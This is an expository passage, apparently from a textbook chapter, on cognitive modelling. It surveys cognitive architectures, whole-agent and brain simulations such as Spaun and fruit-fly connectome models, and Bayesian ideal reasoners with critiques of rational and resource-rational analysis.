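Experimental psychologists also study people in small, controlled situations, and by the early 1970s they had many reliable results. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, the psychologist and AI researcher Allen Newell (1973) doubted that these results were adding up. He admired nearly all of the symposium papers he was commenting on, but he asked his colleagues whether thirty more years of equally good papers would make psychology a mature science.

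Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were exploring, such as the tendency to recall the last few items of a list best, and 24 either-or questions that they hoped to settle, such as whether the mind handles items one at a time or all at once. He complained that in psychology such questions never seemed to get answered. Answering them looks like an efficient way to do science, because twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million.

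In one of Newell's examples, people hear three items in the left ear and, at the same moments, three others in the right. They find it easier to report all of one ear's items and then the other's than to report the items in the pairs that arrived together. An early explanation was that switching between ears takes time. Eighteen years and hundreds of papers later, a new article proposed that the order of reporting matters only because it changes how long each item has to stay in memory. Newell didn't judge whether this was right, but he was confident it would not settle the matter.

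He thought part of the trouble was that people can do the same task by different methods, and psychologists often average across those methods. Suppose ten people each learn a word suddenly, one on the first attempt, another on the second, and so on up to the tenth. Their average score rises by 10 percentage points per attempt, although nobody learned gradually.

Psychologists also described the parts of a process without describing the *control structure* that determines which part acts next. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's model of human memory was precise and influential, but it had no control structure, so they had to build a separate model for each task. Researchers who are free to do that can always think of another way people might have done the task.

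Newell suggested three remedies. First, psychologists could build complete processing models, which carry out the experimental task, as a flow diagram cannot. Second, they could choose one complex task, such as chess, and study all of it, so that every experiment had to fit the others. Donald Dansereau had partly done this for mental multiplication, with problems like 17 × 638. His model contained at least six unknown quantities, such as the time it takes to move a number into memory, and he measured them in separate small experiments instead of adjusting them until the model fitted. Third, psychologists could keep their many small tasks and build a single program to do them all, starting from the instructions for each task.

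### One program for many tasks

Newell spent much of his later career on the single program. With John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, he developed Soar, a *cognitive architecture*. A cognitive architecture is a program that represents the fixed machinery of the mind, including its memories, basic operations and how it chooses what to do next. The architecture stays the same from task to task, and a researcher adds the knowledge each task needs, usually as if-then rules. John Anderson's ACT-R is another well-known architecture.

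Suppose the problem 4 + 3 appears on a screen. The visual part of an ACT-R model might read the numbers and make them available to the model's rules. One rule (if the goal is to add two numbers, look up their sum) then applies and sends a request to memory, which returns the fact that 4 + 3 is 7. Another rule then applies and makes a simulated hand type the answer. Only one rule can act at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds.

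Looking up the fact takes longer if the person has seldom used it. Leaving out context and chance, the usual formula is

time = *F* / (1/√*t*₁ + 1/√*t*₂ + …),

where *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the seconds since each earlier use, and *F* is a number that researchers fit to people's response times. If *F* is 0.05 and a child used the fact 100 and 400 seconds ago, the sum in brackets is 0.15 and she needs a third of a second. If she also used it 25 seconds ago, the sum is 0.35 and she needs only a seventh of a second. When a fact is too weak for memory to return it, a different rule can start counting up from 4. The model therefore predicts both when she will change methods and how long each will take, which is what Newell wanted.

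When Soar has no rule for what to do next, it creates the goal of finding one. It reaches the answer, 7, by counting and stores the result as a new rule, so the next time it can answer without counting.

Researchers can still fit an architecture to their results too easily. Newell himself pointed out that they can program almost any method in almost any architecture. Evidence for a particular architecture therefore has to come from the times and errors it predicts across many different tasks. Modellers also tend to write the rules for each task by hand, whereas Newell wanted the program to work from the task instructions.

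Miłkowski (2015), in *Evaluating Artificial Models of Cognition*, warns that a very complex program may contain thousands of rules, some only there to support the others. He imagines a model that reasons by perfect logic and then discards 20 per cent of its conclusions of one type because people find that type slightly less plausible. Its answers could match people's without its rules resembling anything people do.

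Soar was also incomplete by design. *Foundations of artificial intelligence* (Kirsh, 1991) explains that Soar's designers, like the logicians, assumed that central thinking can be studied apart from perception and movement. ACT-R later gained simulated eyes and hands, but its eyes usually receive letters and shapes that a programmer has already identified.

### The whole iguana

In *Why Not the Whole Iguana?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) thought that AI researchers could include perception and movement in their models if they chose a simpler creature. He observed that they were modelling fragments of human ability, such as playing chess, because a whole human being was too difficult to model. But these fragments have no natural boundaries, so each researcher has to invent them. An iguana is much simpler than a person, yet it must still find food, avoid danger and choose between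 the two. Dennett also allowed for imaginary animals, such as a Martian iguana with three wheels, as long as the modeller also invented an environment for them.

An iguana can't do mental arithmetic, but a complete model of one is still relevant to human thought if human thinking depends heavily on abilities we share with simpler animals. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks believed that it does. According to *Brooks* (2003), a set of University at Buffalo course notes, he considered moving, seeing and surviving to be the hard tasks, and thought that solving them would constrain the solutions to everything else.

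*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) also argued that human intelligence should not be built in pieces, because nobody understood it well enough to divide it into the right pieces or to know how they should connect. A researcher who builds one part alone has to assume what the other parts will supply, and she is likely to assume whatever makes her own part easier.

A planner, a program that works out sequences of actions, may have been tested only in a world like SHRDLU's, with a complete and correct list of objects. Even a camera program that labels 95 per cent of objects correctly will label all 20 objects in a room correctly only 36 per cent of the time, if its errors are independent. If that program supplies the planner's list, the planner will usually start with at least one wrong label, and researchers would not discover this by testing either program alone.

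Brooks thought the researchers in such projects did most of the difficult work themselves, for example by deciding in advance that what matters about a chair is that people can sit on it.

He divided each robot's controller by activity instead. In one robot, the first layer stops it from hitting things, the second makes it wander, and the third sends it towards distant places. Each layer connects sensing to movement, so the robot can operate in an ordinary office with only the first, and the builder tests every new layer on a complete robot. These robots worked in offices without supervision. That is good evidence about getting around, but weaker evidence about reasoning, since wandering through an office requires little of it.

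A complete agent can also be a program. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposes programs that act in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases. Experiments there cost less than experiments with robots, and the researcher still has to deal with an environment built for other purposes.

Sanz, Hernandez and colleagues, in *Methodological Flaws in Cognitive Animat Research*, reject the whole-animal approach altogether. One of their examples is Stickybot, a robot gecko that climbs glass. They accept that it might teach people something about how geckos stick to walls, but point out that studying this requires only the toes. Another group measured the adhesive's properties in the laboratory without building a gecko. Sanz and colleagues add that giving a robot a body, hunger and predators makes its vision problem more lifelike, but also makes it harder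 to find out which causes matter.

The toes stick in much the same way with or without the gecko, but other abilities may depend on the rest of the animal.

### Complete and idealised at once

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer analyses a simulated creature with an ability of this kind. The creature slides left and right while objects fall towards it one at a time, and it must catch circles and avoid diamonds. It senses objects with seven rays, each of which gives a stronger signal the nearer an object is in that direction. The rays feed seven sensory neurons, which connect to five further neurons, and these drive two motor neurons.

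The state *s* of each neuron changes according to

τ d*s*/d*t* = −*s* + *input*,

where the input is a weighted sum of signals from other neurons, plus the signal from the ray if it is a sensory neuron. The state moves towards the current input, slowly if τ is large, and so it still reflects what happened a moment ago.

Beer had a program find the weights by varying them, keeping the versions that performed better and repeating this for 80 generations. In 10,000 new trials, the best agent had an average score of 97 per cent. It wrongly catches a diamond that starts exactly above its centre, because its body and network are symmetrical and nothing pushes it to either side.

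The agent centres itself under an object and then moves back and forth beneath it. With a circle, these movements become smaller until the agent stops underneath. With a diamond, it makes a large movement away. Beer found no neurons that detect circles or corners, and no obvious point in the network where the agent decides. The same signal from the rays can have different effects, depending on how the agent's earlier movements have affected its neurons. A researcher who studied the network outside the body, using still pictures, would have missed the scanning that the agent uses to tell the shapes apart.

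Beer compares such agents to Galileo's frictionless planes, and calls for "frictionless brains". His agent has a body, a world and a task, so it is complete in Dennett's sense. It is also extremely idealised, with 14 neurons and no muscles, hunger or chemistry. A biologist might instead describe a single nerve cell down to its molecules. Modellers can therefore choose how much of a creature to include separately from how much detail to give.

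Since no animal like Beer's agent exists, it isn't obvious what the agent can teach anyone about real animals. Webb, who builds robot models of animals, thinks modellers should study specific creatures in their actual surroundings. She would simplify a real animal rather than construct an ideal one, and make the model more accurate through a series of complete versions. Husbands (2009), in *Never Mind the Iguana, What About the Tortoise?*, defends invented creatures as existence proofs, which can cast doubt on claims that something is necessary. Beer's agent is evidence that a creature can sort objects into kinds without a separate internal symbol for each kind, but researchers have to study frogs or people to learn whether they do it that way.

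### Copying a brain

Some researchers have tried to make their models more realistic by copying animals' brains in detail. In 2015, Henry Markram and colleagues in the Blue Brain Project published a simulation of a piece of cortex from a young rat. It represents about a third of a cubic millimetre, with roughly 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another. Each simulated neuron has a branching shape and its own electrical properties.

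The team fitted the electrical behaviour of the cells to recordings from slices of rat brain, but could not do the same for the connections. With 55 types of cell, there were 3,025 possible pairings of a sending type with a receiving type, and experimenters had measured only a small fraction of them. So the team positioned the simulated cells, found where their branches came close together, and used general rules to decide which of these places had synapses.

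The simulation then produced patterns of activity that nobody had fitted directly. For example, when the researchers raised the level of calcium around the cells, the activity changed from irregular firing to waves in which many cells fired together. But the model left out the rest of the brain, the blood supply, the supporting cells called glia, and learning. It also had no task to perform, such as remembering a list, so although it models tissue in great detail, it hardly models thinking.

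Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues presented in 2012, has far simpler neurons but does perform tasks. It has about 2.5 million neurons, roughly one for every 34,000 in a human brain, each modelled as a point without branches. It takes images of handwritten digits as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm. Its eight tasks include copying a digit, remembering a list, counting and completing a pattern.

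Spaun's modellers decided what each region should compute and then calculated connection strengths that would make the neurons do it, so its ability to count is mostly a result of design. Its errors are more informative. Like people, it remembers the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and its counting times vary more the further it counts. It cannot learn an entirely new task, and most of its connections never change.

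Miłkowski uses Spaun to distinguish a model's *intended focus*, which its makers claim corresponds to the target, from its *scaffolding*, which only helps the model run. Spaun's software runs on a Java virtual machine, a program that lets the same code run on different computers. Critics rightly ignore this scaffolding, since nobody expects to find a Java virtual machine in a brain. Spaun's omission of the branching shapes of real neurons is harder to assess. Spaun does its tasks without them, so they are not necessary for those tasks, but real brains might still use them.

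### The fruit fly's wiring diagram

In 2024, researchers published a map of the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, showing about 139,000 neurons and the synapses between them. Philip Shiu and colleagues used an earlier version of this map to simulate more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every simulated neuron follows the same simple equation. It adds up its inputs, the total gradually decays, and the neuron fires if the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons determines how strongly one affects the other, and the chemical that a neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits others. The only free parameter was the strength of a single synapse.

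The researchers switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar and followed the activity to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model predicted which neurons in between would respond and which could trigger feeding. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions the team tested, and the model also did well on the circuit flies use to clean their antennae. This is impressive for a model that leaves out the shapes of cells, direct electrical connections, all spontaneous activity, and most chemical signals that change a fly's state, including those for hunger. But feeding and cleaning use fairly direct routes from sensing to movement, and a model without hunger or spontaneous activity may do worse on behaviour that depends on what the fly was doing before.

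Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, used the wiring of 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system and treated the properties of the cells and synapses as 734 unknown numbers. They set these numbers by training the network to detect motion in films, without using recordings of the cells, so they had to assume that the circuit's function is to detect motion. The network's predictions of how the cells respond agreed with findings from 26 earlier studies.

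An example with two neurons shows why wiring diagrams need such additions. When the first neuron sends the second a signal of 10 units, the second fires if its threshold is 5 but not if it is 15. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar found that larger simulated networks with identical wiring but different cell properties could do the same task with quite different internal activity. With recordings from a small subset of the neurons, a model could often predict the activity of the rest.

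The maps published in 2024 also stopped at the neck. In 2025, two groups released maps that include the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems demonstrated a version of the Shiu model connected to a simulated body, which walked, cleaned itself and fed. The engineers chose a few neurons to act as commands, and ready-made controllers turned these commands into leg movements. The demonstration is therefore poor evidence that the brain's wiring produced the walking. It also illustrates Brooks's concern about connections between parts, because the engineers had to invent the link between brain and body.

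### Bonini's paradox

If researchers did copy everything, they might end up with a second system they don't understand. In 1963, Charles Bonini published a detailed simulation of a business firm and had trouble explaining some of its results. John Dutton and William Starbuck later named the general problem *Bonini's paradox*: as a model becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand. Beer likewise thinks realistic models are often as hard to understand as the original system.

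Even Beer's own small agent was difficult to analyse. Its 14 neurons and the two coordinates of the falling object make 16 quantities that change together, and nobody can picture a space of 16 dimensions. He made progress by concentrating on the tiny part of this space that the agent passes through when it catches or avoids an object.

The great advantage of a complete model over a brain is that a researcher can do almost any experiment on it. She can record every neuron at once, start again from exactly the same state, change a single connection and compare the results. In Beer's agent, she could silence every possible combination of neurons in 16,384 runs. In the fly model, she could silence each neuron in turn, but silencing every pair would take about 7.8 billion runs. At one second per run, a single computer would need nearly 250 years. She would have to choose which pairs to try, and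 to do that she needs some idea of how the brain works.

A modeller can also use a complicated model to find out which of its details it needs. Researchers in the Blue Brain Project later replaced the branching cells in their rat simulation with points and adjusted the connections to compensate. The simplified circuit kept much of the original's activity, which suggests that this activity doesn't depend closely on the branches. Nobody could do the same experiment on a living rat. But the original simulation left out learning, so the result doesn't show whether a rat needs the branches to learn.

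## Ideal reasoners as models of real ones

The rat simulation and Spaun both represent some of the mechanisms that produce thought. Philosophers, economists and many psychologists leave out these mechanisms and describe an *ideal reasoner*, an imaginary person who believes and chooses exactly as probability theory and decision theory require.

An ideal reasoner has a degree of belief in every statement, from 0 if she is certain it is false to 1 if she is certain it is true. Her degrees of belief are *coherent*, meaning they obey the rules of probability. If she believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow, she believes to degree 0.4 that it won't. Suppose someone else believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and also to degree 0.6 that it won't, and will therefore pay 60 pence for a bet on either that returns £1 if it wins. She will buy both bets for £1.20 and get £1 back whatever the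 weather. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, which is certain to lose money overall.

When the ideal reasoner learns something new, she revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

Here P(*H*) is her *prior*, her degree of belief in a hypothesis before she sees the evidence *E*, and P(*H* | *E*) is her *posterior*, her degree of belief afterwards. For example, a cyclist whose lamp goes out might give a prior of 0.8 to a flat battery and 0.2 to a blown bulb. If the lamp flickered before going out, as happens with half of flat batteries but only a tenth of blown bulbs, her posterior for a flat battery is 0.8 × 0.5 divided by (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.95.

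She then chooses the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If a working lamp is worth 10 to her, a battery costs 4 and a bulb costs 1, the battery has an expected utility of about 0.95 × 10 − 4, or 5.5, and the bulb about −0.5, so she buys the battery.

The rules of probability also give every logical truth a probability of 1. The ideal reasoner is therefore *logically omniscient*. She is certain of all logical truths and of everything that follows from what she is certain of. For example, an ideal reasoner who is certain of the basic rules of arithmetic already knows that 8,051 is 83 × 97, whereas most people who see the number can't tell whether it is prime.

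### A standard and a description

Some researchers use ideal reasoners as a standard for judging how well people think, while others use them to predict what people will do. Both uses involve a reasoner who knows more logic than any real person, but this unrealistic assumption needs a different defence in each case.

Human error does not refute a standard. Teachers mark arithmetic tests against a list of correct answers, and nobody objects to the list when every pupil makes mistakes. But anyone who applies a standard to people who can't meet it still has to explain why it suits them. Few people would criticise someone for failing to see at a glance that 83 divides 8,051.

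A psychologist who uses the ideal reasoner to predict behaviour has to show that people's ignorance of logic makes little difference to her predictions, or that she can add it to the model later. Human errors count against her model. The Dutch book argument doesn't support it, because the argument shows that people have a reason to be coherent, not that any of them are.

Noam Chomsky's theory of language is a well-known idealised description. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he wrote that linguistics is mainly about an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by distraction or limits on memory. He called a speaker's knowledge of the language *competence* and her actual use of it *performance*. Most people get lost in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". With a pencil and some time, they can work out that the dog chased the cat,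 the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died. This suggests that they know the rule for putting one clause inside another, but that their memory fails when they have to apply it twice.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that ordinary people are competent reasoners, and that their mistakes in experiments reflect failures of performance or a lack of education.

This defence is convincing when a researcher can name the limit that causes a mistake, remove it and see the mistake disappear, as happens with the pencil. Otherwise she could blame any failed prediction on performance. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda to their subjects, and about 85 per cent judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. That judgement breaks a rule of probability, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.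 Both statements were short and the subjects could see them, so limited memory does not obviously explain the mistake.

### Rational analysis

John Anderson, who developed ACT-R, turned the ideal reasoner into a method for psychology in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). He called it *rational analysis*, and human memory was one of his main cases. The method has six steps:

1. State the goal of the system. Memory should supply the facts that a person needs now.
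2. Describe the environment mathematically. For memory, this means how the chance of needing a fact depends on how often and how recently the person has needed it before.
3. Assume as little as possible about the mind's limits. Anderson assumed only that considering each memory has some cost.
4. Work out the best behaviour, given the first three steps.
5. Compare it with the results of experiments.
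6. If they don't match, revise the earlier steps and try again.

A person makes the best use of memory by considering the facts most likely to be useful first, and stopping when the chance of needing the next one, multiplied by its value, falls below the effort of considering it. If a useful fact has a value of 10 and considering one takes 0.5 units of effort on the same scale, a person should ignore any fact with less than a 5 per cent chance of being needed, so some forgetting is a sensible way to save effort.

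Anderson and Lael Schooler checked the second step by counting words in two years of *New York Times* headlines. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear on a given day. The chance fell steeply at first and then more and more slowly. People's memory for what they have learned declines in much the same way, and the ACT-R formula for how long it takes to recall a sum has this shape too.

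Rational analysis stays at Marr's computational level, so it can explain why memory fades in this way without explaining how the brain produces the fading. The headlines matter because the researchers measured them independently of anyone's memory. When nobody measures the environment, a modeller can use the sixth step to adjust her assumptions until the predictions fit the behaviour.

### Predicting films, poems and pharaohs

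Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, similarly took their priors from real-world data. They asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film will take in total if it has taken 10 million dollars so far. Other questions concerned life spans, poems, the reigns of pharaohs, cakes in the oven and time spent on hold. Each student answered one question on each of five topics.

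The ideal reasoner needs a prior for each topic, and the researchers built most of these priors from public records, including data on 5,302 films, 1,000 poems and 619 cake recipes. They also assumed someone is equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings. The reasoner then guesses the median of her posterior, so the true total is as likely to be above her guess as below it.

Most films take little and a few take a fortune. The prior probability of a total *T* is roughly proportional to *T*^(−γ), where γ is a number that describes how quickly large totals become rare. If a film has taken *t* so far, the posterior probability that its total will exceed *x* is

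(*t*/*x*)^γ.

Setting this to one half gives a best guess of 2^(1/γ) × *t*. For films this is about 1.5 times the takings so far. The same rule would be absurd for life spans, since it gives a 10-year-old girl five more years and her 75-year-old grandfather another 37. Different priors lead to different kinds of rule:

| Topic | How the totals are distributed | Best guess | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
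| Life spans | Around a mean of 75 years | About 75, then slightly more than the person's age | 18 years old: about 75 |
| Film takings | Many small, a few enormous | Multiply by about 1.5 | 40 million dollars: 60 million |
| Pharaohs' reigns | Mostly short, with long ones increasingly rare | Add about 6.5 years | 11 years so far: 17.5 |

The students' median answers matched the ideal predictions for films' takings and running times, life spans, the lengths of poems and terms in the US House of Representatives. They were also close for the baking times of cakes, which follow no simple curve. For pharaohs' reigns, the students' answers followed the right kind of rule but were too high. Another 35 students thought a typical reign lasted 30 years. An ideal reasoner who shared that belief would add about 12 years instead of 6.5, and her answers would be close to the students'.

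The results on the first five topics are impressive because the researchers adjusted nothing to fit the answers. The other topics are weaker evidence. The good match for pharaohs depends on a prior that came from students. Nobody was sure of the true distribution of time on hold, so the researchers chose the prior that best fitted the answers. They also had to drop a question about how long a marriage would last, because 52 per cent of the answers were "forever".

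### What one person knows

Since each student answered only once per topic, the match might exist only in the average. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed in 2008 that this was possible. In their model, each person remembers two cases of each kind and predicts the smallest remembered value that is still possible. Someone who remembers relatives who died at 70 and 89 predicts 70 for a man of 50 and 89 for a man of 75. For a man of 95, she adds a fixed percentage to his age. Other people remember other relatives, so the median of many guesses can follow the true distribution even though nobody knows that distribution. This model fitted the original averages better than the ideal reasoner did.

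Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tested it by asking 35 people 20 questions on each topic. After the first question, the computer chose each new number at random between zero and the person's last answer. Someone who remembers only two lifespans, 70 and 89, will sooner or later answer 70. Every later question is then about a man younger than 70, so she must keep answering 70. If an ideal reasoner instead picks each answer at random, in proportion to its posterior probability, her answers will in the long run follow her prior distribution, whatever the first question was, so the method shows what she knew at the start.

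Nearly everyone's answers kept changing with the question. Over the last ten film questions, each extra dollar in the question raised the answer by an average of 86 cents, whereas the model with two remembered cases predicted about 15 cents. The ideal rule of multiplying by 1.5 would have raised it by $1.50, so people did not follow that rule exactly either. The ideal reasoner fitted the overall spread of answers much better for films and pharaohs, while the two-case model did slightly better for poems and life spans.

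So people probably don't rely on two fixed cases, but they might still consider very few at a time. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that someone who remembers many cases and retrieves a new handful for each question could give the same answers as the ideal reasoner in their experiment. They also admit that they can't observe a person's prior separately from the way she picks her answer, because they have to infer both from the same responses.

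### The charge that the models are too loose

Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a broader complaint in "Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?" (2011). They argued that much Bayesian work tried to explain behaviour from the environment and the ideal response to it, without committing to any account of what happens in the mind, and they compared this to behaviourism. They also thought the models were too loosely constrained. Bayes' rule itself does little to restrict them, and modellers choose the hypotheses that a person considers and her prior for each, seldom measuring either independently.

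The study of films and poems avoids much of this criticism because most of its priors came from records, but it still relies on an assumption about how people turn beliefs into answers. If a person is 70 per cent confident that the left-hand box contains the prize, one modeller may predict that she will always choose it, and another that she will choose it 70 per cent of the time. *One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reports that many successful Bayesian models make the second assumption, although always choosing the likelier box would win more often. A modeller who can choose between these assumptions after seeing the data can fit more results than one who has to choose beforehand.

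Nick Chater and several other leading Bayesians replied in the same journal that hardly anybody held the extreme position. They said that rational analysis was meant to be combined with work on mental processes and the brain, and that the assumptions about what people know are the substance of each theory. Some Bayesians have since compared their framework to a programming language, which nobody can refute, although particular programs written in it can be wrong.

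This is a good defence of particular models. It also means that many successful models would not show that the mind is Bayesian in general, just as many useful programs don't show that the brain uses the language they are written in. Marcus and Davis (2013) question that general claim, especially the idea that the mind's inferences are optimal or nearly so.

### Uncertainty about logic

Other researchers have tried to correct the false assumptions behind the ideal reasoner one at a time. The philosopher Ian Hacking began with logical omniscience in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967). In the usual theory, the reasoner spreads her belief over everything that is logically possible, which Hacking replaced with everything that is possible as far as she knows. She must be certain of a logical truth only if she knows it is true, and must add the probabilities of two statements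 only if she knows they can't both be true.

A person who has not tried to factorise 8,051 may then believe to degree 0.5 that it is prime. When she finds that 83 divides it, she must lower her degree of belief to 0. A bookmaker who already knows the factors can take her money, but this doesn't show that she is irrational, just as a gambler isn't irrational for losing to a bookmaker who already knows who won a horse race. A bookmaker who knows no more than she does can't construct a bet that he knows she will lose.

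Scientists need some such change to describe their own reasoning. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* describes Bayesian theory as intended, at least in part, to systematise the reasoning that everybody does intuitively. In 1915, Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity implied a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. This greatly increased his and other physicists' confidence in the theory, even though they had learned no new fact about Mercury. A logically omniscient physicist would have known that the theory implied the drift as soon as she understood it. Garber's solution is to treat "the theory implies the drift" as one more statement that a person can be unsure of.

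Hacking had reason to choose a modest title. If people must respect only the logic they know, a person who never checks whether her beliefs conflict can escape criticism by remaining ignorant. To criticise her, a theorist has to say how much logic she ought to have worked out, and probability theory doesn't contain an answer.

### Computations that a mind can finish

Psychologists face a related problem even when a person knows every relevant rule, because she may have no time to apply them. Vul and colleagues note that just six variables can be connected as causes and effects in more than three million ways, and that there are over 100,000 ways to sort ten objects into groups. With 100 yes-or-no facts, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need roughly 40 trillion years. (AIXI, an ideal model of general intelligence, goes further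 still, since no computer could carry out its calculations exactly.)

Iris van Rooij argues that psychologists should reject a model if no mind with human resources could do the computation it describes. This applies even to a model that describes only what people compute, not how. She, Johan Kwisthout and Todd Wareham point out that approximation doesn't automatically solve the problem, because for many Bayesian models, finding an answer reliably close to the right one is also too hard.

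Her usual remedy is to restrict the problem. Suppose the 100 facts are connected so loosely that a person never has to consider more than five of them together. The work then takes roughly 2⁵ × 100, or 3,200, steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The total number of facts can grow without making the work unmanageable, as long as the number that interact stays small. This resembles Simon's near-decomposability, but here it is a claim about the problems that people can solve.

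One might object that such calculations concern the worst cases, which people may seldom meet. Van Rooij can answer that the modeller should then say which cases people do meet. That would make the model easier to test, because it would imply that people do badly when many facts interact, even if there are few facts in total.

### Deciding from one imagined case

People might also save time by considering a few randomly chosen possibilities instead of all of them. For example, a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. Given her experience, the probability that the bridge is quicker tonight is 0.7. If she always took the bridge in such situations, she would be right 70 per cent of the time.

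But she has no such number in her head. She can only imagine one plausible evening's traffic at a time, and the bridge is quicker on 70 per cent of the evenings she might imagine. Statisticians would call each imagined evening a *sample*. If she imagines one evening and acts on it, she takes the bridge with probability 0.7 and the tunnel with probability 0.3. Her chance of being right is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

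If she imagines three evenings and follows the majority, she takes the bridge with probability 0.784. Her chance of being right is then 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 0.61, which is only 3 percentage points higher than if she imagines one evening.

Now suppose she plays a game of many such choices. Acting on each choice takes 10 seconds, and she scores one point if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. The table shows how her average score per hour depends on the time she needs to imagine each sample.

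| Samples per choice | Correct choices | Score at 0.1 seconds per sample | At 1 second | At 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a random guess) | 50% | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 1 | 58% | 207 | 190 | 139 |
| 3 | 61% | 214 | 170 | 88 |
| 7 | 65% | 219 | 138 | 52 |

If each sample takes one second, she does best with a single sample. If it takes five seconds, sampling takes so long that she should guess, and if it takes a tenth of a second, seven samples are better than one. Extra samples help most when each has a probability close to 0.7 of being right. At 0.5 they don't help at all, and near 1 they add little because the first sample is almost always right.

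Vul and colleagues calculated the best number of samples when a person doesn't know the probability in advance and every value is equally likely. If a mistake loses as much as a right answer gains, one sample is best unless acting takes at least about ten times as long as imagining a sample. They also found that a person who stops as soon as the samples clearly favour one option needs about equally few.

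There is some evidence that people do this. Noah Goodman and colleagues reanalysed the answers of more than 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two categories. On average, the answers matched those of an ideal reasoner who weighs every possible sorting rule. But each person seemed to have picked one or a few rules and kept to them, and people picked the more probable rules more often.

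This would explain how people can seem ideal on average when no individual is. However, the calculation assumes that the driver imagines each kind of evening with the right probability. In a complicated situation, drawing even one sample with the right probability can be very hard, so van Rooij's objection may still apply. The argument also depends on saving time for further choices, so someone with all afternoon to make a single important decision has little reason to stop after one sample.

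### The best use of a limited mind

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this kind of argument into a general method, *resource-rational analysis*, which they set out fully in 2020. The researcher first asks, as Anderson did, what problem the mind has to solve. She then proposes a set of procedures the mind could use and specifies how much time or effort each takes. She works out which procedure best balances accuracy against time and effort, compares its predictions with people's behaviour, and revises her assumptions if they don't match. She no longer assumes an ideal reasoner's unlimited time and memory, but she still assumes that people make the best possible use of what they have.

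The method can make an apparent bias look sensible. People remember extreme events better than ordinary ones and give them more weight in decisions. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that this might be a rational use of limited time. Suppose an investment has a 1 per cent chance of ruining someone. If she imagines ten possible outcomes, sampled according to their true probabilities, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of them is ruin. If extreme outcomes come to mind too easily, she will overestimate how common they are, but she is less likely to overlook ruin, the outcome that matters most. Her estimates become more biased but vary less, which is the same trade-off the psychologist made when she assumed that her four learners all had the same learning rate.

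Working out the best procedure can be harder than the original problem, so a person who did it every time would save no effort. Lieder and Griffiths don't need to assume that people do this, because evolution or long practice may have given them good habits. But researchers then need some evidence that this happened. A version of Jones and Love's complaint also applies. A modeller who can freely choose how much time and effort each mental step takes could probably make almost any behaviour look optimal, so she needs to measure these separately, for example by timing how long people take to recall a single case.

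### Advice for limited thinkers

Philosophers disagree about whether the ideal reasoner should guide people who can never become one. Jennifer Carr's "Why Ideal Epistemology?" distinguishes ideal norms, which evaluate beliefs without regard to human limits, from non-ideal norms, which most people can satisfy most of the time. Carr defends the study of ideal norms. A person who is unsure whether 8,051 is prime may have done nothing foolish, but her uncertainty can still fall short of an ideal norm.

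Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that people can benefit from moving closer to the ideal even if they never reach it. The person who believed to degree 0.6 both that it would rain and that it wouldn't could lower both degrees to 0.55. Her sure loss on the two bets would then fall from 20 pence to 10. Her beliefs would also become more accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy squares the gap between each degree of belief and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one) and adds the results. Her inaccuracy would fall from 0.52 to 0.505 whether or not it rained.

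If she keeps 0.6 for rain and lowers only the other belief, to 0.4, she also becomes fully coherent. However, her score is then 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't, and the second is worse than her original score. The advice to be more coherent is therefore incomplete, because some ways of following it can leave a person further from the truth.

In *Idealization in Epistemology* (2023), Daniel Greco suggests that philosophers should treat their theories more like scientific models. They can use a logically omniscient reasoner to study how evidence supports a theory, and a different model to study how people learn mathematics. On this view, they needn't expect ever to reach a single theory without idealisations. His proposal is close to Weisberg's multiple-models idealisation, and it leaves open which model a person should consult when she wants advice.

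David Thorstad's *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024) shifts attention from what people believe to how they inquire, including what they look into and for how long. Someone who sees that 8,051 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and then turns to something more important, may have inquired rationally even though she is still unsure whether it is prime. Carr and Thorstad could both be right about her, since Carr can judge her belief and Thorstad the way she reached it. If a bank's security depended on 8,051 being prime, stopping there would be careless, although her degree of belief would be the same.

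## Ideal models of general intelligence

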